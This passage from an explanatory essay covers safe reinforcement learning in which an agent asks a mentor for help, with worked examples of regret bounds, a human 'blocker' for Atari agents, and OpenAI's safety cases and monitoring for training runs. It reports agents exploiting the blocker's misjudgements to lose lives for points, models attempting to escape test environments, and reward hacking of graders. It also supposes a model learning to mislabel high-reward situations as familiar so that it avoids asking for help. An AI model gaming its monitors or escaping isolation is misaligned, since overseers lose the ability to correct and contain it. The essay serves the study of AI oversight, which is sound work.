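The percentages are the chances of a catastrophe at some point in the run. In the first row, catastrophe is almost certain even though the average risk per step falls towards zero. The total risk falls only in the last row, where the steps must be 1,000 times as safe for a run 100 times as long.

### A mentor the agent can ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make this total risk the quantity to control. At each step the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. The mentor shows what he or she would do, and the agent does it. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened so far. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs,

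μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Multiplying payoffs of 0.99, 1 and 0.9 gives an overall chance of 89%. If one payoff were 0, the product would be 0 whatever the others were, whereas a sum would let the good steps make up for the bad one.

Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero.

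The agent never observes a payoff. This is realistic, because people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody learns little about the risk. The agent learns about the true objective only from the mentor's actions, which spares designers from having to write down what counts as a catastrophe. The payoffs can't affect what the agent does, so the guarantee covers every payoff function that fits the theory's assumptions.

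An agent can't learn from a mentor it rarely asks unless one answer tells it something about other situations. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption they use *local generalisation*. If a is the mentor's action in situation x, and a′ is the mentor's action in another situation x′, then

|μ(x, a) − μ(x, a′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Using the mentor's advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as using the mentor's advice for the current situation. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02 between the two situations, using the advice from the similar one lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

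### Why the agent may have to keep asking

Local generalisation alone is not enough to make learning safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. This means there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if it knows L and all the situations in advance.

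The proof constructs such a problem, in which each situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section determines which action is completely safe there. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Because the risk is zero at every edge, neighbouring sections can have different safe actions without violating local generalisation. An answer from the mentor in one section therefore reveals nothing about the others.

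Suppose L = 1, the run has a million steps, the range has 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent then asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections. It can only guess in these sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about e^(−11), or less than 1 in 50,000.

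The proof fails if there are too few sections or too many. With only 1,000, the agent could ask once in each, and with a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even a million of them would leave a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. Such a number exists whenever the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero.

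### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The mentor in this proof follows a rule that has no pattern and gets more complicated as the run gets longer. Real mentors may be more predictable. Suppose the coding agent's mentor approves any command that affects fewer than some number of files. The agent knows that the rule has this form but doesn't know the number. Each answer narrows the range of possible numbers, and that range applies to every future command.

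Learning theory measures the complexity of such a class of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the rules can produce every combination of yes and no. The file rules have a VC dimension of 1. For a single command, some rule allows it and another forbids it. But no rule forbids a command that affects 10 files and allows one that affects 1,000.

An opponent who chooses the situations could still force mistakes by always picking one near the middle of the range where the agent is unsure. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on the best possible learner, and it is infinite for a cut-off on a continuous scale.

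Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and the share of the time it asks the mentor a question both approach zero. The agent must know which class the mentor's policy belongs to. That class must also have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated in any small part of the range. Ordinary online learning works under these same conditions. It is still an open question whether a finite VC dimension is enough against an opponent who can pick any situation.

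### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. Keep a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each the same weight.
2. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor at random. Reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
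4. Look for an earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If the nearest one is too far away, ask the mentor. If it is close enough, take the action.

The weighting method in the first three steps, called Hedge, limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor. The distance check limits the harm each disagreement can do, because the agent takes only actions the mentor has chosen in similar situations.

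Multiplying the limit on the number of mistakes by the limit on the risk from each one gives a limit on the total risk. Suppose one number describes each situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes in T steps, and each adds a risk of at most about 1/T^(2/3). In a million steps, that is 100 mistakes with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, for a total risk of 1%, and the agent asks on about 10% of steps. In a billion steps, it is 1,000 mistakes with a risk of 1 in a million each, for a total risk of 0.1%, and the agent asks on about 3% of steps. The total risk falls despite the additional mistakes because the agent sets a stricter standard in a longer run for what counts as familiar.

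### Environments with no way back

In the 2024 model, an agent that never did anything useful could have a perfect record if doing nothing was safe. The agent's behavior also did not affect which situations it was judged on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must also earn reward in a world its actions permanently change.

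A problem called Heaven or Hell illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which, so it can't safely try or ignore either one. Most theories of reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is periodically reset or can recover from any error. Others evaluate the agent only against what it could still achieve from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there can change its reward.

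The 2025 paper compares the total rewards of an agent and a mentor that start in the same state and act separately for T steps. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, the agent's regret is T − 1, almost the maximum.

The main result is that an agent that avoids catastrophe as reliably as the 2024 model requires will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. The proof works because the earlier guarantee covers every suitable payoff function at once. Some of those functions can represent the chance of moving to one part of the world rather than another, so an agent that does well on all of them must end up in much the same places as the mentor. If the differences between the agent and the mentor add up to at most 0.01 over 10,000 steps, the theorem limits the agent's lost reward to about 100 out of a possible 10,000.

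This seems to be the first guarantee of its kind for worlds with irreversible errors and infinitely many states, where an agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. But the limits improve very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks like 1/T^(1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of questions in a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
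|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

These are upper limits, and an agent might need fewer questions in practice. But a language model uses thousands of numbers to represent a piece of text. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm "is not ready for practical usage", partly because listing the candidate policies takes too much computation. They suggest starting the agent with existing examples, so that it wouldn't have to learn everything about the world by asking.

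### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier approach that doesn't use distances between situations. The agent considers many models of the world and gives each a probability based on what it has seen. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a threshold, then judges each plan by its worst result under any of them. It can defer to the mentor when even its best plan looks worse than doing so.

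Suppose a coding agent wants to delete some old files. It has three models of the company's computer system, with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The first two predict that the deletion will free up space, and the third predicts that it will destroy the customer records. The agent considers the models in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 95%, it considers only the first two and deletes the files. If the threshold is 99%, it must also consider the third, so it asks before deleting them. The threshold makes this agent less pessimistic than one that assumes the worst about every reward it has never seen, however unlikely the worst may be.

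Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. In the long run its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and its chance of deferring approaches zero. The proof relies on the assumption that one of the agent's models is true. If none of the three models in the example had included the customer records, no threshold would have made the agent ask.

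Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is an idealisation that has to calculate probabilities for a huge range of possible worlds, which is why Plaut and colleagues avoided this method. Their own agent only needs to measure how similar situations are. They also point out that the pessimistic agent's reward guarantee is assessed from wherever the agent has ended up. This is weaker than a guarantee that compares the agent with a mentor who might have gone somewhere better.

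Plaut's agents are not guaranteed to find the best possible policy, and Cohen and Hutter's mentor guarantee does not ensure this either. According to the 2025 paper, Kosoy's 2019 method can find that policy if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But the method assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses.

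### A person with a hand on the controls

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a more direct kind of help in *Trial without Error*. While an agent learned to play Atari games, a person watched and replaced any action that would lead to a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for trying. A second neural network, the *blocker*, learned to imitate the person's decisions, and after about four hours it took over from the person for the rest of training.

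This worked when the catastrophes were easy to recognise. In Pong, for example, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen. The blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agent still learned to play well.

The exception was Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. Ordinary agents had learned to lose lives there because they could then collect the level's easy points again. The blocker reduced these deaths but didn't eliminate them, because the agent found situations that the blocker misjudged and increased its score by exploiting them. The blocker had become another proxy for the person's judgement, and it failed under optimisation as other proxies do.

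Labour was the other problem. The blocker needs examples of attempted catastrophes, and the person has to watch everything else while waiting for them:

time needed = examples needed × time per action ÷ share of actions that are catastrophic.

Suppose the blocker needs 1,000 examples of catastrophic actions and a person takes one second to check each action. If one action in 100 is catastrophic, collecting the examples takes about 28 hours. If one in a million is, it takes almost 32 years of continuous checking. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to harder environments because rarer catastrophes require more human labour to train the blocker.

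### What the mentor has to know, and when

The guarantees in the mentor papers compare the agent with its mentor, so they ensure safety only if the mentor is safe. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error at each of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an agent that matched this mentor would have no regret. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes systems should always have a mentor who is almost certain to be safe, and that "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether" if nobody qualifies.

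Whether anyone qualifies as a mentor depends on what they can see. If an expert approves deleting a folder without knowing that two customers share it, the approval is dangerous and teaches the agent the wrong lesson about similar cases. Evaluators who see only the log of an episode have the same weakness, but here one bad judgement may do permanent harm.

The theory also assumes that action can wait until the mentor decides. That isn't true for a car about to leave the road or a surgical patient in an emergency. Software agents usually could wait, but developers often let them continue while monitors look for trouble. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face incident. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated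 investigators examine anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and its staff must then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Although this is much faster than a three-day audit, the response still comes after the agent has acted, and an agent that takes one action per second could take 3,600 actions in that hour.

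Recognising an unfamiliar situation may be the hardest requirement. The 2025 algorithm needs exact distances between situations, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody knows how to build one. In their example of a doctor reading X-rays, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a system that compared only the spots' sizes would treat two very different cases as alike. Such jumps are common in computer commands. Two deletion commands can differ by one character, although one removes a temporary folder and the other removes everything.

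A better measure of similarity would put those two commands far apart. The algorithm doesn't need a description of the measure, as long as it can identify the nearest earlier situation. But some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. The 2024 paper proves that this is impossible in general, even for a class with a finite VC dimension and well-spread situations.

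Safe learning is also harder when an agent earns reward for acting without help. The agents in the mentor papers have no such incentive, because they follow a fixed procedure for deciding when to ask. The Road Runner agent did have this incentive, and it found the blocker's errors. If designers trained a language model on a proxy reward and let it decide for itself when a situation was familiar, it could learn to classify high-reward situations as familiar.

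### Checking before the run begins

People can require evidence that an agent is safe before it acts at all, rather than wait for it to ask for help. Regulators do this before an aircraft carries passengers. A *safety case* sets out such evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context.

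OpenAI applied this idea to training in 2026. In August, Help Net Security reported that the company was delaying its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a leading model. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

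OpenAI's proposal combines many of the methods used to correct a proxy with limits on what a model can do. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would search their training tasks for flaws that reward hacking could exploit and adjust the graders to penalise such hacking. They would also test whether models can escape from their isolated environments, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the approval procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

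In the mentor model's terms, the whole run is one action and the reviewers are the mentor. Their task is easier in one respect, because they can refuse a run without knowing the best way to train a model. Not starting a run is normally safe, whereas a surgeon can't safely stop in the middle of an operation. But the reviewers also have to judge a policy that doesn't exist yet, since the run will change the model they have evidence about. The guidelines include a plan to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, but this again depends on discovering the problem in time.

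Isolation gives developers more time to correct a model's mistakes. If a model in training can't reach anything outside its test environment, its mistakes are mostly recoverable, which brings a high-stakes run closer to a low-stakes one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now considers it responsible to train its leading models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the system. Their failed attempts are useful evidence, but they put only a limited bound on the chance of failure and reveal little about escape methods that only a more capable model would think of.

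This is OpenAI's own account of its precautions, and it doesn't show that a safety case has prevented an accident. Commercial pressure may also affect how strictly reviewers apply the rules. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its training in September as a reason for common standards. The company wants all developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

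The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, when isolation is no longer practical. For example, a coding agent that maintains live software needs access to the systems it could damage. OpenAI's November account also describes safety reviews before employees use a model and before its public release. At those stages, the company relies more on other controls and on the model's alignment, which training on a faulty proxy can undermine.
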